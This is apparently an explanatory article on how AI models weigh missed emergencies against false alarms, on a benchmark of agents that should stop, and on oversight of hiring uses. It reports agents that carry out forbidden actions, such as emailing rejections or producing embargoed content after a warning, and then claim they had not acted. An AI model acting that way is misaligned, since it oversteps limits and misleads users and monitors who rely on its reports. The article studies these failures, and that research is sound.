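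This helps explain an earlier failure of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI. In a test, it caught about 48% of 64 emergencies, missing roughly 33, and wrongly referred about 10% of 512 other cases, or roughly 51. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked the same patients well by risk. When Yamin and colleagues told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals.

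Much of the problem therefore probably came from how the service weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, rather than from gaps in its medical knowledge. This weighting doesn't explain all of it, because the service missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues also could not reproduce the service's exact configuration.

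GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but less than instructed. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted when they ran with little or no reasoning. Without stated costs, each model behaved as if it had its own cost ratio, which varied with the model and its reasoning setting, so a deployer that omits the costs leaves the ratio to the model.

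An employer could set a ratio for hiring in the same way, by stating how many unnecessary interviews are as bad as one wrongly rejected applicant. But the employer pays for the interviews, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrong rejection, so a model that follows the employer's ratio may still give the applicant's interests very little weight.

### Stopping: agents that act first

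A model that has recognized a problem may still go ahead. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They created 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which has a changed detail such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool.

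An agent passes a pair only if it handles both halves correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have stopped. In the category for high-stakes actions, they passed an average of only about 36% of pairs.

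The agents were hardly more careful when a task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They refused in 63% of these cases, compared with 62% when the task only asked for information.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped, it carried out the action and then reported that it had not. This is rare, but a user who reads that report has no reason to look for damage. For example, an agent might email ten rejections and then report that it is waiting for approval. A monitor that read only the final message would count this as a success, so it also needs the log of the agent's actions.

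Agents often had the relevant information before they failed. In tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the warning. That alone doesn't prove that the model recognized the warning, but in one run GPT-5.4 mentioned a label reading "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content anyway.

Newer models may do better, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

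### Ten applicants, real or invented

In all three experiments, the models could obtain the facts that mattered, but users often leave such facts out. Suppose someone uploads ten CVs and writes, "Rank these ten applicants." The user might be a student who risks a poor mark on a class exercise with invented applicants, or a recruiter who will interview only the top three, leaving seven people with no chance at the job.

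Anthropic's policy would require the recruiter to have a qualified person review the ranking and to tell the applicants about the AI. The disclosure requirement would not apply to the student, who has no applicants.

If a real hiring decision and an exercise come with identical prompts and files, a model, a monitor and a probe all have the same evidence in both cases, however capable the model is. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 such prompts a month, of which 300 concern real hiring. Treating them all as exercises would miss 300 serious cases, while treating them all as real would cause 700 false alarms.

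The files may contain clues about whether the applicants are real, such as a course title or a working phone number. These clues can mislead, because a teacher may use realistic CVs and a recruiter may remove names to reduce bias. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that models did almost as well when they had to infer the profession as when the text named it. Here, though, the field is obvious, and the model has to infer whether the applicants exist.

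The deployer could supply that fact in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot. But the deployer may leave it out because the same product serves schools and employers, or may get it wrong, even unintentionally. For example, a company might build a training tool with the instruction "All applicants are fictional" and later sell it to recruiters without updating the text. The model would then have a plausible but false reason to treat the ranking as harmless, and it couldn't check the employer's hiring records.

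### Ways to supply the missing facts

The easiest remedy is for the model to ask, "Are these real applicants?" In the example, 700 students a month would each spend a few seconds answering an unnecessary question. A useful follow-up question for the recruiters would be whether someone will read all ten applications. But users can answer incorrectly, and if software submits the CVs overnight, nobody is there to reply, so the model has to wait or guess. An agent that asked about everything would also be useless, which is why AgentAbstain penalizes agents that hold back when they should act.

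When the intended trade-off is unclear, Yamin and colleagues recommend asking or using a clearly stated default that puts safety first. For the ten applicants, a model could assume they are real, give reasons for each applicant's rank and recommend that a person read every application. For the students, this means little more than a longer answer, a much smaller burden than having every ranking wait for a human reviewer.

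A cautious answer is also harder to define in hiring than in triage. Sending a patient to hospital is usually the safer error, but any ranking of job candidates puts someone last. The confidentiality results suggest that a model that assumes high stakes may reveal information it should protect.

Developers could instead require customers to state before deployment whether the output concerns real people, who acts on it and who reviews it. The model and any monitor could then use those answers. This takes time, and one answer can't describe every use of a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI required customers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations, according to the changelog in its usage policies. It still requires advance approval for a few uses, including law enforcement. Hiring involves far more customers, so approving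 each one would be slow, but requiring a short declaration, with updates when the use changes, seems manageable.

An audit can check whether the declarations are true. Suppose that in 100 of the 300 real hiring rounds, nobody reads the applications that the model ranked low. An auditor who examines 50 of the 1,000 prompts at random should find about 15 real rounds, including about five with this problem. That would show that the problem exists, but about 95 other affected rounds would go unexamined, and the applicants in all 100 may already have lost the job.

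The audit also needs the employer's records of who read which files and which applicants it interviewed. The developer doesn't have these records, but a contract could require the employer to keep them and show them to an auditor. The employer would then store applicants' personal data for longer, so the auditor should receive only what is needed to check the declaration.
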